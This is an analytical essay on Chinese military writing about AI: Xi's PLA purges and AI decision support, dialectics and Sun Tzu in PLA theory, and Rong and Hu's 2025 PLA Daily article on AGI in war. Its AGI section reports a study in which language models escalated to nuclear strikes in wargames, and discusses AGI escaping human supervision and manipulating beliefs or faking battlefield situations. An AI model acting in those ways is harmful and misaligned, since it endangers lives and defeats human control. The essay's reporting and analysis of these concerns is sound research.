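The Party officially expects a great deal of its commanders, and Xi has been removing them. According to China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, the current wave of purges began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. In October 2025 the Party dismissed nine officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the CMC. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into General Zhang Youxia, also a CMC vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations.

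The last two cases were unusual. China Leadership Monitor observed that Xi had rarely dismissed operational commanders in the earlier waves, possibly because he needed their expertise. Lim describes Zhang and Liu as the last men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six generals who joined the CMC in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains, according to *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* from the American think tank CSIS. His career has been in discipline and personnel. Further down, the purges have reached almost every part of the PLA, including its academies, according to CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*.

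Lim sees a contradiction in the PLA insisting that experienced commanders are irreplaceable just as it is running out of them. It is not quite a strict contradiction, because the doctrine requires a human to decide, and a newly promoted general meets that requirement and can be punished just as the previous one could. But Sun and Li base the commander's role partly on experience and intuition, which officers do not gain by being promoted.

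Xi may hope that AI will fill the gap. Lim discusses a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who had studied the PLA's purchasing requests. They argued that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may turn to AI decision support to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The Takshashila Institution also found that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around the PLA's lack of combat experience. Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI, and takes this as a reason to doubt that such a strategy would succeed.

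Both findings can be correct. An inexperienced general could sign every order but in practice follow the software, because he has little basis for overruling it. The official line in PLA Daily could stay the same. The purges may therefore make the commander's authority a formality sooner than faster warfare would.

AI may not help such a general much if his subordinates are afraid. Suppose ten brigades report 90 percent of their vehicles ready when the true figure is 60. Planning software that relies on these unchecked reports will propose an operation the brigades cannot carry out. Lim argues that purges encourage such false reports, which then become data for the systems meant to correct human misjudgement. Software that works mainly from sensor data, such as target recognition or submarine tracking, is much less vulnerable to false reporting.

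The leadership knows about false reporting. Lim cites disciplinary rules that the CMC introduced in late 2025 against faking combat readiness and inventing training results. PLA Daily also writes about bad data, and Lim counted about 340 articles that connect AI with the quality or management of its data. None of them connected officers' political reasons for lying with the data that military AI would use. Lim concludes that whether the newspaper is barred from printing the connection or nobody there has made it cannot be determined from open sources. The purges may remove some officers who falsify reports, as Xi would presumably argue, but successors who fear being purged also have reasons to exaggerate.

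Lim wrote in August 2026 that one Central Committee meeting would be enough to rebuild the CMC, and inferred from the delay that Xi found the vacancies acceptable. The committee met in October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but ABC News still described him as the CMC's only member besides Xi, which fits Lim's reading.

Xi has filled the posts below more quickly. Channel NewsAsia's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. In November The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported that insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing had revealed new heads of the theatre commands, which would run joint operations in a war.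 Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA whom Lim cites, expects the disruption to be temporary. He worries more about the late 2020s, when commanders with better credentials will have less standing to contradict Xi if Xi becomes too optimistic about a war.

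## Marxist dialectics and classical strategy in Chinese theories of AI warfare

PLA writers who expect machines to take over combat draw on the same theory as those who insist on human commanders. Much of it is dialectics, a set of ideas about how things change that Marx and Engels took from the German philosopher Hegel. Many writers also quote Sun Tzu, the ancient author of *The Art of War*.

### Four dialectical ideas

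Quantity turns into quality when gradual changes add up to a change in kind, as when heated water finally boils. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878), Engels illustrated this with a military example from Napoleon. Two Mamelukes, Egypt's skilled horsemen, could beat three French cavalrymen, and a hundred of each were evenly matched, but a thousand Frenchmen always beat fifteen hundred Mamelukes. The French were worse riders but more disciplined, and discipline matters much more in a massed charge than in a scuffle.

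PLA writers reason in this way about speed and data, often without naming the law. A 2021 PLA Daily essayist described the OODA loop shrinking from three days to almost nothing and concluded that war was entering an age of instant kills. Zhang and Meng apply the same reasoning to information, arguing that once a commander has too many reports, the task changes from addition to subtraction (从加到减).

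The unity of opposites means two opposed things depend on each other and can turn into each other. Mao's main essay on dialectics, *On Contradiction* (1937), gives attack and defence as an example. The Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾, joins "spear" and "shield", from an old story about a merchant who claimed his spears could pierce anything and nothing could pierce his shields.

Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming of NDU applied the image of spear and shield almost literally in January 2026, when they predicted a "spiral contest" between drones and counter-drone weapons. The spear includes swarms, such as the hundred drones one soldier controlled in a Swedish exercise. They expected defenders to respond with lasers, microwaves and drones that hunt other drones.

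Mao held that a complicated situation contains many contradictions, and that one of them, the principal contradiction, governs the rest. After the Japanese invasion, he ranked the conflict with Japan above the one between Communists and Nationalists, which justified an alliance between the two parties. He also held that one side of each contradiction is dominant at any given time. Yang Lan reasons similarly about joint planning in the October 2026 PLA Daily essay. Because AI connects every service and domain, planners are tempted to spread their effort evenly and waste it. Yang wants them to put most of their effort into core targets and key nodes, and to shift the balance as the battle changes.

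In spiral development, an old feature returns in a more advanced form. Knights wore armour, for example, but armies largely gave it up once guns could pierce it. It returned on tanks, whose engines could carry thicker plate. In Wang Huaimin's theory, each age of war produces the technology that ends it. This pattern is closer to a staircase, in which continuity and disruption alternate.

The older stages also persist within the newer ones, and the PLA budgets for all of them. On 10 March 2026, its spokesman Zhang Xiaogang named intelligentization as a spending priority for the first time, alongside mechanization and informatization, Guo Yuandan reported in Global Times.

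### Engels on technology

Another passage of *Anti-Dühring* supports the writers who stress technology. Engels wrote that once armies put a technical advance to military use, it almost forcibly changes how they fight, often against their commanders' will. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* ("Grasping the Timing and Momentum of Military Intelligentization"), published on 24 October 2026, opens with Engels's sentence and turns immediately to AI.

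Engels had in mind the recent war of 1870, in which the French and Prussian infantry both had breech-loading rifles, which fired much faster than older guns. At Saint-Privat on 18 August the Prussian Guard attacked in columns, and the five regiments most heavily engaged lost over a third of their men in less than two hours. Under such fire the soldiers kept breaking out of their columns into loose groups of skirmishers, against orders, and the Prussians fought that way for the rest of the war. Engels concluded that the soldiers had judged the situation better than their officers.

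The Engels quotation, placed at the start of an essay on AI, makes a forecast look like a law. If technology has always forced armies to change, AI will too, and a commander who resists will lose. The quotation probably also protects the author somewhat. An officer who argues that technology overrides commanders may seem to contradict Mao, but few editors at a Party newspaper would object to the argument when it comes from Engels.

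The quotation is weaker evidence than this use of it implies. Engels was explaining changes that had already happened, and his rule does not predict the direction of the next one. Faster rifles pushed decisions down to private soldiers, who had to find their own cover. AI could push decisions down to drones, or up to a general who sees every platoon on a screen. In Engels's account, the soldiers also worked out the new tactic themselves, so a writer who stresses human initiative could equally quote it.

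Zhang Xicheng makes a similar argument without invoking Engels. Zhang writes that war never evolves at an even pace, because at certain moments some force suddenly pushes it into a new dimension, and that today this force is intelligentization. Zhang describes preparing for it as both a compulsory exam question and a quiz question that goes to whoever presses the buzzer first (抢答题). But the first gap the PLA must cross, Zhang writes, is in its thinking, not its equipment. The essay thus begins by arguing that technology drives war, then argues that officers must change their thinking before the technology is of any use. A dialectician would see these claims as consistent, because in dialectics technology and people act on each other.

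### Conscious initiative

Writers who stress the role of people rely on the concept of 主观能动性, or conscious initiative, the capacity to understand a situation and deliberately change it. In *On Protracted War*, Mao treated it as distinctively human, though he added that a commander can win only within the limits of material conditions. An early example of the argument about AI is a November 2017 article by Zhang Fengpo, cited by the Taiwanese scholar Hsieh Yu-lin. In its title, Zhang demands that military intelligence "highlight the role of people".

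Mao's *On Contradiction* helps explain how both camps can claim Marx. Mao wrote that material forces are normally decisive, and that anyone who denies this is no materialist, but that theory and politics become decisive in certain conditions. He gave no precise rule for recognising those conditions, so writers who emphasise algorithms can appeal to the normal case, and those who emphasise commanders to the exception.

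Yang organises the essay on planning around four "dialectical relations": broad coverage and focus, machine assistance and human leadership, preset plans and constant revision, and the benefits of AI and its safety. On the second, Yang writes that machine intelligence is "always" (始终) a tool that assists and executes, and cannot replace people's conscious initiative, strategic judgement or creativity. Yang therefore gives people the usual role of setting the goals and approving the final plan.

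Yang recommends both halves of every pair, but the balance between coverage and focus is supposed to shift with the battle, while people always lead machines. Dialectics does not justify that difference. In Mao's version, the dominant side of a contradiction can change, so a strict dialectician would have to admit that the machine might one day become dominant. The permanent human lead must therefore have another basis, presumably the official line on commanders.

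Yang's demand for revision also makes it harder to keep humans in the lead. Yang wants algorithms to compare the plan with the battle and adjust it within minutes or even seconds, but nobody can approve a new version every few seconds. Yang's solution is to fix the strategic limits, core goals and overall layout in advance and leave the tactical details adjustable. Yang does not say whether a person or a program would make those adjustments.

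PLA Daily has applied another of Mao's phrases to machines. In 1936 Mao called "learning war from war" the Communists' chief method, and argued that people who had never been to school could learn to fight by fighting. On 3 November 2026 the newspaper published *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* ("How to Learn War from War in the Intelligent Age"). In this essay the learner is the combat system, which analyses the enemy in real time, absorbs lessons and repairs its own weak points through "self-learning, self-organization and self-iteration". The phrase connects machine learning to the revolutionary tradition, but no longer supports Mao's point about what unschooled people could learn.

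### Sun Tzu, stratagem and Go

Sun Tzu thought the best general makes the enemy give in without a battle. He preferred to attack the enemy's plans first, then its alliances, then its army, and to besiege cities only as a last resort. He also called war a way of deception, in which an army should seem far away when it is near and unable to attack when it can. The Chinese term for this skill is 谋略, or stratagem, which means beating opponents through what they think or feel.

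A PLA Daily (2020) essay on why commanders must control their anger gives a classic example. In the war between Liu Bang and Xiang Yu that preceded the Han dynasty, Xiang Yu left his general Cao Jiu to hold the city of Chenggao, with strict orders not to come out and fight. Liu Bang's soldiers came up to the walls, shouted abuse and waved banners showing animals and Cao's name. Cao put up with it for a while, then charged out and lost his whole army.

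The story suggests how AI could serve stratagem, though the essay is not about AI. Liu Bang needed to know that Cao had a temper. Zhang and Meng expect algorithms to extract such personal traits from intercepted communications, which could help a modern commander choose which opponent to provoke. The banners would not have provoked software in command of the city, but other bait, such as decoys imitating a weak force in retreat, might have led it to send troops out if the attacker had learned what it responded to.

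Pang Hongliang's plan to threaten a president with a tiny drone is close to Sun Tzu's first preference, attacking the enemy's plans, because it bypasses the army and targets the person who makes them. But a strategist can reach the idea of bypassing the army without Sun Tzu, as Douhet's theory of bombing shows.

Sometimes the classical quotation adds little to the argument. The 2021 PLA Daily essay on drones and counter-drone warfare begins its argument with Sun Tzu's remark that whoever knows when to fight and when not to fight will win. It then compares the two kinds of operation by their aims and the forces they use, with Nagorno-Karabakh as the example. Sun Tzu's remark supports the uncontroversial advice to understand both kinds of operation before fighting, but the comparison would be just as good without it.

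The heading above the quotation is more apt. It refers to victory through 庙算, the "temple calculation" in which ancient rulers weighed their chances before a war. Software that simulates thousands of possible battles in advance has much the same purpose.

Go has had more influence on the argument itself. Players win by surrounding territory, not by capturing a king, so several fights go on at once and an early stone may become important fifty moves later. Mao compared guerrilla bases to moves that control empty space on the board. In 2017, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao likened the Go player to a campaign commander, which made AlphaGo's victories seem relevant to command. Without that comparison, the argument would need another reason to apply AlphaGo's results to war.

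### Whether the theory changes the conclusions

One test of how much dialectics and Sun Tzu influence PLA writers is whether these writers derive predictions about AI from them that a reader who rejects both would also reject. Such predictions are hard to find.

The argument about speed, for example, can be made without dialectics. The law of quantity and quality implies that speeding up the OODA loop will at some point produce a different kind of war, but not at what speed this will happen. That depends on how long people take to understand a situation and respond, which is a matter for psychologists. The law is equally vague about history, since it fits both the three stages of modern war that PLA theorists usually count and the five-stage scheme Hsieh describes, which begins with swords and then firearms.

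The 2020 PLA Daily essay on the risks of military AI opens with the dialectical idea that technology extending human abilities also brings great dangers. But a Western strategist could accept every step of its argument. The author explains the arms race with the prisoner's dilemma, which American mathematicians devised at RAND in 1950, and attributes the temptation to strike first to the shorter time for decisions.

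Non-Marxists also predict sudden breaks in the history of war. In the early 1980s, Soviet officers such as Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, trained in the same dialectics, argued that new sensors and precision weapons amounted to a revolution. American analysts took up the idea and called it the "revolution in military affairs". Dialectics may have helped the Soviet officers notice the change early, because it taught them to expect leaps, but people who weren't Marxists also found their argument persuasive.

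Some evidence suggests that reasoning from historical stages may have influenced what Chinese theorists concluded about AI. Jia and Wang, the civilian scholars who expected war to remain informatized, examined AI's effects on individual weapons, force structure and the process of fighting rather than reasoning from historical stages. Wang Huaimin started from the succession of stages and concluded that AI would open a new age, for which China should explore a new model of deterrence between great powers.

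The different starting points may explain part of this disagreement, but PLA theorists who share Wang Huaimin's training also disagree with one another on the question. Iida traced their disagreement partly to their expectations about the technology, which do not depend on Marx.

Ideology could also influence military AI directly. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, notes that NDU's 2020 textbook *Science of Military Strategy* ties intelligentization to the Party's absolute leadership. Mayer infers that military AI will have to be politically reliable, perhaps through filters on its training data or answers, and that it may then ignore perspectives the Party distrusts. Mayer also thinks the PLA will use AI to speed up centralised decisions rather than delegate more of them. These inferences are reasonable, but Mayer describes no PLA system that works this way. The constraint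 would also come from the Party's wish for control, which a ruler with no interest in dialectics might share.

Yang's claim is the best candidate for a distinctively Marxist prediction because the word "always" makes it apply however good machines become. Many non-Marxists want people to keep control of war for legal or moral reasons, but most would say that whether machines can plan better than people depends on how good the machines become.

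Yang's claim can mean two things, however. If conscious initiative belongs to people by definition, even a program that won every war game would count as a tool, and the claim predicts nothing. If Yang means that plans made under human leadership will always beat plans made by machines alone, the claim is a prediction that could turn out to be false.

The PLA could test the second version by pitting the two kinds of planner against each other in war games, though Yang does not suggest this. At least one PLA researcher has asked for this kind of evidence. In a set of short statements in PLA Daily (2019), Yao Jian, who trained as an engineer, urged colleagues to combine theory with technology and to test new operational concepts by experiment.

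## General and superhuman AI in Chinese military and academic writing

Yang Lan's claim that machines will always be tools would be hardest to defend if a machine could think as well as its commander. Few PLA writers discuss such a machine, but Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) do in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which filled a page of PLA Daily on 21 January 2025. They expect AGI to upset ideas about war far more than mechanization or informatization did, though they think war will remain a human affair.

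Both authors work at NDU's College of Joint Operations. Hu, the major general who analysed DARPA's Deep Green project in 2016, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so he presumably knows the limits of software that simulates battles. Xi personally signed the order for one of Hu's military awards, and by 2020 Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

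The article opens with the questions of whether AGI merely improves what armies already have and whether it will make war disappear, be the ultimate deterrent, change the nature of war, or overturn the theory of war. An editor's note defines AGI as human-level intelligence.

### More than an enabling tool

Chinese economic planners often use the word 赋能 ("enabling") for technology that upgrades an existing business. According to Rong and Hu, many people expect large language models to do only this for armies. Those people are thinking of cyberweapons, which delivered less than many countries once expected.

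Rong and Hu reply that AGI is entirely different. It would react far faster than a person and know far more, which would improve every autonomous weapon and make swarms very hard to stop. They consider it more important that AGI would speed up science and technology.

The article gives this claim about science one sentence, but it could matter more than anything else in the article. Suppose two countries have equally good weapons that improve by 5 percent a year, and AGI then lets one country do four years of research in one. After five years, that country's weapons are about 2.7 times as good as at the start and its rival's about 1.3 times, so its weapons are about twice as good as its rival's. Its lead would keep growing as long as its research stayed faster, unlike the lead from a single better missile.

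The example assumes that only research limits weapons development. A new missile also needs a factory, flight tests and trained crews, and AGI would probably speed these up less than it speeds up calculation. Mathematics has fewer such obstacles, and the effect appeared there early. In *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？* ("Can AI Become a Subject and Truly Surpass Humans?"), an October 2026 interview, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang was already explaining why AI could solve mathematical problems that people had long failed to solve.

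### Whether AGI would end war

The hope that AGI might end war rests on the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars happen because the two sides misjudge each other's strength or will. If two governments each believe they have a 70 percent chance of beating the other, they cannot both be right, but both may choose to fight. If both learned from reliable software that the odds were really 80 to 20, the weaker one would have a good reason to give up what it expected to lose anyway.

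Rong and Hu accept that AGI could prevent much miscalculation. But they point out that some wars have other causes and that uncertainty is part of war. They also expect AGI to add uncertainty, because its workings are opaque and nobody has experience using it. They call this an "artificial intelligence fog", after Clausewitz's fog of war.

Their case is stronger than they make it. Blainey's mistake would disappear only if both governments believed the same estimate. Each hides its best weapons from the other, so their software would work from different data. A government told it had only a 20 percent chance of winning might also suspect a trick.

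Rong and Hu also describe a "rationality problem". AGI may make fewer mistakes than people but still make leaders so confident that they take reckless gambles. They argue that AGI favours the attacker, which makes striking first the best defence.

In a hypothetical case, two states each have 100 missile launchers, and AGI lets whichever attacks first destroy 80 of the other's before they can fire. Striking first would leave a state facing only 20 launchers, and waiting could leave it with only 20 of its own. If both expect war, both have a reason to attack immediately, even if both would prefer peace. But if a first strike could destroy only 10 launchers, a state would lose little by waiting.

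The danger therefore depends on AGI helping attackers more than defenders. The article's only support for this is that fast swarms are hard to stop, but AGI could also help a defender move launchers, place decoys or intercept missiles. Rong and Hu still state the point without qualification, though they present many of the article's other alarming ideas as questions.

They are also sure that AGI will spread. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are hard to acquire, they write, while AGI is easy to use and to build into other weapons. They fear that countries with weaker technology will send immature AGI weapons into battle. They also expect cheap AGI-based equipment to start a new arms race, much as recent wars have led small and medium-sized countries to buy drones in bulk. Such spread is plausible if somebody steals or releases a finished model, but much less plausible if countries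 have to build their own, which takes enormous computing power.

### The ultimate deterrent

Rong and Hu define the ultimate deterrent as a weapon so powerful that nobody can actually use it, with nuclear weapons as their example. They ask whether AGI, which acts fast and has no empathy, might become another.

They see a dilemma over whether people or AGI should have the authority to fire. If people keep it, the deterrent effect will be "greatly diminished", presumably because people may hesitate. If AGI has it, human lives depend on a machine that has no stake in them. The dilemma is real, but they overstate the loss of deterrence. People control nuclear weapons today, and the weapons still deter, because an enemy cannot count on those people hesitating.

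AGI is also harder for outsiders to measure than a warhead, so Rong and Hu expect states to overestimate an opponent's AGI. An overestimate might frighten a state into keeping the peace but, given their argument about striking first, it might also lead the state to attack before the imagined lead grows.

To show what machines might do with the authority to fire, Rong and Hu cite research at "Cornell University" in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. The researchers actually worked at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern University and a wargaming centre at the Hoover Institution, while Cornell hosts the server where they posted the paper. Rong and Hu otherwise report the study correctly. All five models escalated, and some used nuclear weapons even in a scenario that gave them a neutral position. These results are a good reason not to let the language models of that time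 command missiles, but they are weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave.

Jia and Wang expected AI to leave nuclear deterrence stable and to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence. But the AI they had in mind was a tool that follows rules, not a machine that might disobey.

Rong and Hu ask whether people will be unable to supervise and control AGI if it one day surpasses them. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that he has never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. Hinton has elsewhere allowed one exception, a baby that gets its mother to do what it wants. Rong and Hu add that some research teams doubt whether people could supervise a superintelligent AI, and they call the matter "worthy of deep reflection".

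The article never says that AGI will escape control. It attributes that warning to Hinton and unnamed researchers, and only asks whether AGI could do so. This may be honest uncertainty, but it is also a convenient way to raise the subject in a newspaper whose official line is that people stay in command.

### Blood, language and human nature

Rong and Hu ask whether a fight between machines would still be war. They suggest that a much weaker side might have no chance to act, and that a wargame might settle the result before any fighting began. The suggestion deserves some attention because it comes from a designer of wargames, but it has the same problem as Blainey's argument, since the loser would have to trust the simulation.

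Rong and Hu also suggest that AGI might make violence unnecessary by influencing what people believe. They borrow this idea from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that language shapes everything people do, so a machine that masters language could change civilisation without being conscious. Harari says computers would not need to send killer robots because they could get people to pull the trigger. Rong and Hu add that AGI could fake the situation on a battlefield or turn public opinion before a conflict starts. They say early signs of this have already appeared in recent local wars.

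Rong and Hu ask whether force would still belong in the definition of war if an army could break an enemy's will this way. Clausewitz defined war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do one's will. Rong and Hu keep the element of compulsion but are prepared to accept war without bloodshed. They conclude that war may change its form, but its essence lies in "human nature" (人性), which comes from culture, history, behaviour and values and would be very difficult for AI to copy in full.

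Writers on narrow AI can defend the role of the human commander by pointing to things that people do better than machines. That defence is much weaker if a machine matches people at most cognitive tasks, so writers on AGI need to appeal to some quality other than intelligence. Human nature suits this purpose well, and it also lets two officers predict an enormous upheaval without contradicting the doctrine that people are decisive.

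Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun (2025), two professors at Peking University, make a more precise version of the argument in *人工智能与国际关系学：重新找回“人”* ("AI and International Relations: Bringing the 'Human' Back In"). They divide human nature into 仁, benevolence, and 智, intelligence. They argue that AI can imitate both but has no inner experience of either, so it is "human-like but not human". They are writing about how scholars should study world politics, and their distinction does not settle who should command, because an AI general with no inner experience might still win battles.

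Rong and Hu argue from human nature that people should control AI, because somebody might misuse it in a moment of passion. Their translator finds this logic strange, since the passion is human too. The argument makes more sense if they mean that some people should restrain others, as when a headquarters restrains an angry officer in the field. They also argue that people must supervise AI because people train it and so pass on their biases, but this works only if the supervisors don't share those biases.

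Rong and Hu are more definite about the theory of war. They report that people have given language models classic works of philosophy, history and economics, and that the models combined the arguments and produced views of their own, "not without originality". AGI might therefore help people rethink the theory of war. But they write that war is also a matter of practice, which AGI cannot do.

This is probably the weakest claim in the article. If an AGI controlled drones, as they expect, it would be taking part in war and could learn from the results. They may mean that it would never risk death or be held responsible for its orders, which is a different and better argument.

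The article ends by urging readers to embrace AGI boldly but stay cautious. It says their first tasks are to learn to cooperate with AGI and to guard against an adversary's AGI surprise attack. The column's editor, Ye Chaoyang, is less enthusiastic in an afterword, citing Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. In Ye's view, people who think they have come 90 percent of the way to better AI may have come barely 10 percent. Ye also refers to AI's "enabling" applications, a term the article calls inadequate.

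### The English wording

A translator produced the full English version with the help of AI, edited it, and published it on the forum LessWrong in 2026. The translator says an earlier partial translation on the blog Red Dragon 1949 contained errors. The translator's notes quote many of the Chinese phrases, and most of the renderings are sound.

| Chinese | Published English | Closer or alternative rendering |
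|---|---|---|
| 赋能 | enabling | empowering |
| 网络战武器 | cyberwarfare capabilities | cyberwar weapons |
| 攻强守难 | strong in offense and difficult to defend against | attack is strong, defence is hard |
| 人性 | human nature | humanity |
| 根本做不到 | fundamentally incapable of grasping | simply cannot do |
| 突袭 | surprise strike | surprise attack, or a surprise |

The English word "grasping" changes the point about practice because it suggests that AGI fails to understand something, while the Chinese is about what AGI can do. Similarly, 人性 can mean humanity in the sense of kindness, which fits the deterrence passage, where the authors complain that AGI lacks empathy.

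The word 突袭 matters most because it occurs in Rong and Hu's main practical warning. The translator insists that they mean a deliberate attack with AGI, not a technological surprise. That may be right, but Chinese writers also use the word in 技术突袭, a common translation of "technological surprise", which DARPA exists to prevent. Rong and Hu could therefore be warning that an enemy might suddenly attack with AGI, or that an enemy might suddenly turn out to have it. China would need better defences in the first case, and better intelligence and more research of its own in the second.

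### The two meanings of 通用人工智能

The larger difficulty is that the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. The word 通用 in it means "in general use" or "for all purposes", and Chinese officials apply it to many ordinary things. Wen and Yang, for example, call AI a 通用技术, a general-purpose technology like electricity. A 通用大模型 is a general large model, as opposed to one for a single industry.

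Chinese has a clearer term, 强人工智能 ("strong AI"), which Liu Yuqing and colleagues (2021) used for AGI in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"). They clearly meant more than useful software, since they worried about models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They recommended strict limits on an AGI's basic values and measures to select its motives. Gao Wen, a co-author, had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, so at least one adviser with access to China's leaders took AGI seriously.

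Other writers use 通用人工智能 in the strong sense. Zhao uses it for a system that would coordinate every ability and that does not exist yet. Zhao places super AI beyond this and describes it as an independent subject that can reflect on its own thinking.

Rong and Hu give the Chinese term once and then write "AGI" in Latin letters. The translator takes this to mean the transformative kind, and the editor's definition supports that reading. But their usage is not fully consistent. They call large language models "a representative form of AGI", and they defend AGI's importance partly by listing what armies already do with AI, from intelligence analysis to logistics. They seem to alternate between describing a future machine and a better version of the present ones. Ye returns to the Chinese characters in the afterword, where the translator switches to "general-purpose AI". "AGI" would fit at least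 as well there, because Ye is describing a path from specialised to general and from weak to strong.

### Whether China is pursuing AGI

The ambiguity matters because American officials have used China's supposed ambitions as a reason to hurry. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

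*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues, mostly from official documents and institutions, that the Party has made AGI a top priority. The State Council's 2017 AI plan lists mathematical models for 通用人工智能 as a research subject. In 2018 Xi told scientists to enter AI's uncharted zones. He did not use the term AGI, but Johnson thinks the remark presupposed an interest in it. Local programmes followed from 2020, and in August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" plan set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

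If a document urges people to apply 通用人工智能 now, the term means general-purpose software, because human-level machines do not exist yet. In 2023 more than 120 enterprises entered a competition in Inner Mongolia with the term in its name, and more than 300 teams entered one in Anhui for "innovation applications". Anhui paid subsidies to winning projects that settled in the province. These were industrial contests, and they provide little evidence of Chinese thinking on human-level machines. The same is true of the industry ministry's call in June 2025 for both general and industry-specific large models.

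Other evidence does concern AGI. In 2023 the city of Beijing promised to explore new paths towards 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence) through robots and brain-inspired systems, which suggests that the term meant a technology that did not yet exist. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with the backing of two ministries, has the task of building agents with core human cognitive abilities. Johnson is right that Chinese governments pay for AGI research. The documents don't show that this research is central to their strategy, since a large state pays for many kinds of research.

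Johnson also translates a phrase from Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo, 占领先机, as seizing "the decisive opportunity". The Chinese means getting in early, and "decisive" is Johnson's addition. Johnson quotes the head of Alibaba as saying that AGI is certain and that the ultimate goal is superintelligence. This is good evidence of what Alibaba wants, but Johnson presents it as a sign of what the state wants.

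Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reach the opposite conclusion in a 2025 article for The Wire China. They find that the leadership's national goal is economic development through the wide adoption of AI. China's leaders have not made AGI a target, they write, and most influential advisers doubt that it is close. They also see no sign of a huge state investment like the Manhattan Project. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the fear of China to argue against regulation.

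Kyle Chan, a RAND researcher, came to a similar view in *Does China Care About AGI?* in February 2026. By the translator's account, Chan found that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI and that the record of Xi's April 2025 session does not contain the term. Johnson sees tacit approval of AGI in the same session, reading Xi's general calls for breakthroughs in light of earlier plans, whereas Chan expects a priority to be named. Chan's approach is safer, because under Johnson's, almost any speech about advanced technology could count as evidence of support for AGI. The AI+ plan is also consistent with Chan's view, since it sets numerical targets for adoption (70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030) but none for matching human intelligence.

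The sceptics' evidence does not cover work that is likely to be kept secret. The Manhattan Project was secret, so the absence of a visible equivalent is weaker evidence than it seems. A very large AGI project would still need chips, electricity and well-known researchers, which are hard to hide, but a modest military one might escape notice. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in another 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that he had no insight into China's defence sector.

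Chinese companies do want AGI. Chan quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calling AGI the firm's destination, and the head of Zhipu has said much the same. But Chinese companies are short of computing power. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing "pursuing" AGI with "racing" for it. China is pursuing AGI, in that companies aim to build it and governments fund some of the research. Public evidence up to early 2026 does not show the state racing for it, with the funding and deadlines that would involve. Confusing the two could be dangerous. According to the Taiwanese broadcaster SET News, a former White House official wanted the United States to study options, including military strikes on Chinese data centres, in case China reached AGI first, and the Chinese commentator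 Hu Xijin responded by threatening missile strikes on the American mainland.

### After January 2025

Rong and Hu's article fills a small part of the gap that Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted. It shows that a senior PLA scholar had thought about AGI as a force that might escape control, and that the army's newspaper gave the idea a full page. The translator goes further and warns against assuming that no one at the highest levels in China is thinking strategically about AGI. The warning is reasonable, but a professor at NDU is not at those levels, and the article does not call for China to build AGI.

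Rong and Hu's article also seems to have had no successor. Its translator found none, and noted that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek released its R1 model the day before the article appeared, which may partly explain the shift, because officers now had a strong Chinese system to try out. Searches for later Chinese military texts on AGI found nothing of similar scope, though a PLA journal closed to outsiders could contain such a text. A more systematic test would be to count uses of the term in a collection like RAND's, which covers January 2024 to July 2025 and so includes articles from before and after Rong and Hu's.

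PLA Daily has meanwhile returned to describing AI as "enabling". *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* ("Use AI Well to Empower Combat Power: The 'Virtual Battlefield' Comes Ever Closer to Real Combat"), by Zhang Kejin, Li Bingfeng and Mao Zhipeng (October 2026), describes a Rocket Force brigade training against a computer-controlled enemy. In the exercise, an unknown aircraft approaches, jamming fails, and the crew has to shoot it down as it closes from five kilometres to one. In his comment, Zhang Kejin calls AI a "new tool" that soldiers must master. Sun Bolin (2026) likewise presents AI as supporting combat power in *强军利器的人工智能技术* ("AI Technology as a Sharp Tool for a Strong Military").

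Another essay in the newspaper that month, *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military Rules Before Algorithms"), argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only after armies changed their organisation, tactics and command. If AGI is like these weapons, having it first might matter less than knowing how to use it. Rong and Hu could reply that AGI, unlike earlier weapons, could help design the tactics for its own use.

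Their question about the theory of war came up again in November 2026, in a much more modest form. Li Shuwu (2026), in *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* ("Intelligent Technology Empowers the Practical Use of Military Theory"), wants AI to find trends in war, test ideas in simulations and turn abstract theory into modules that units can call up and combine. Li thinks AI can change how people understand war as well as give them better tools. But in the essay people still produce the theory and AI helps them apply it, and Li does not ask whether a machine might produce a better one.

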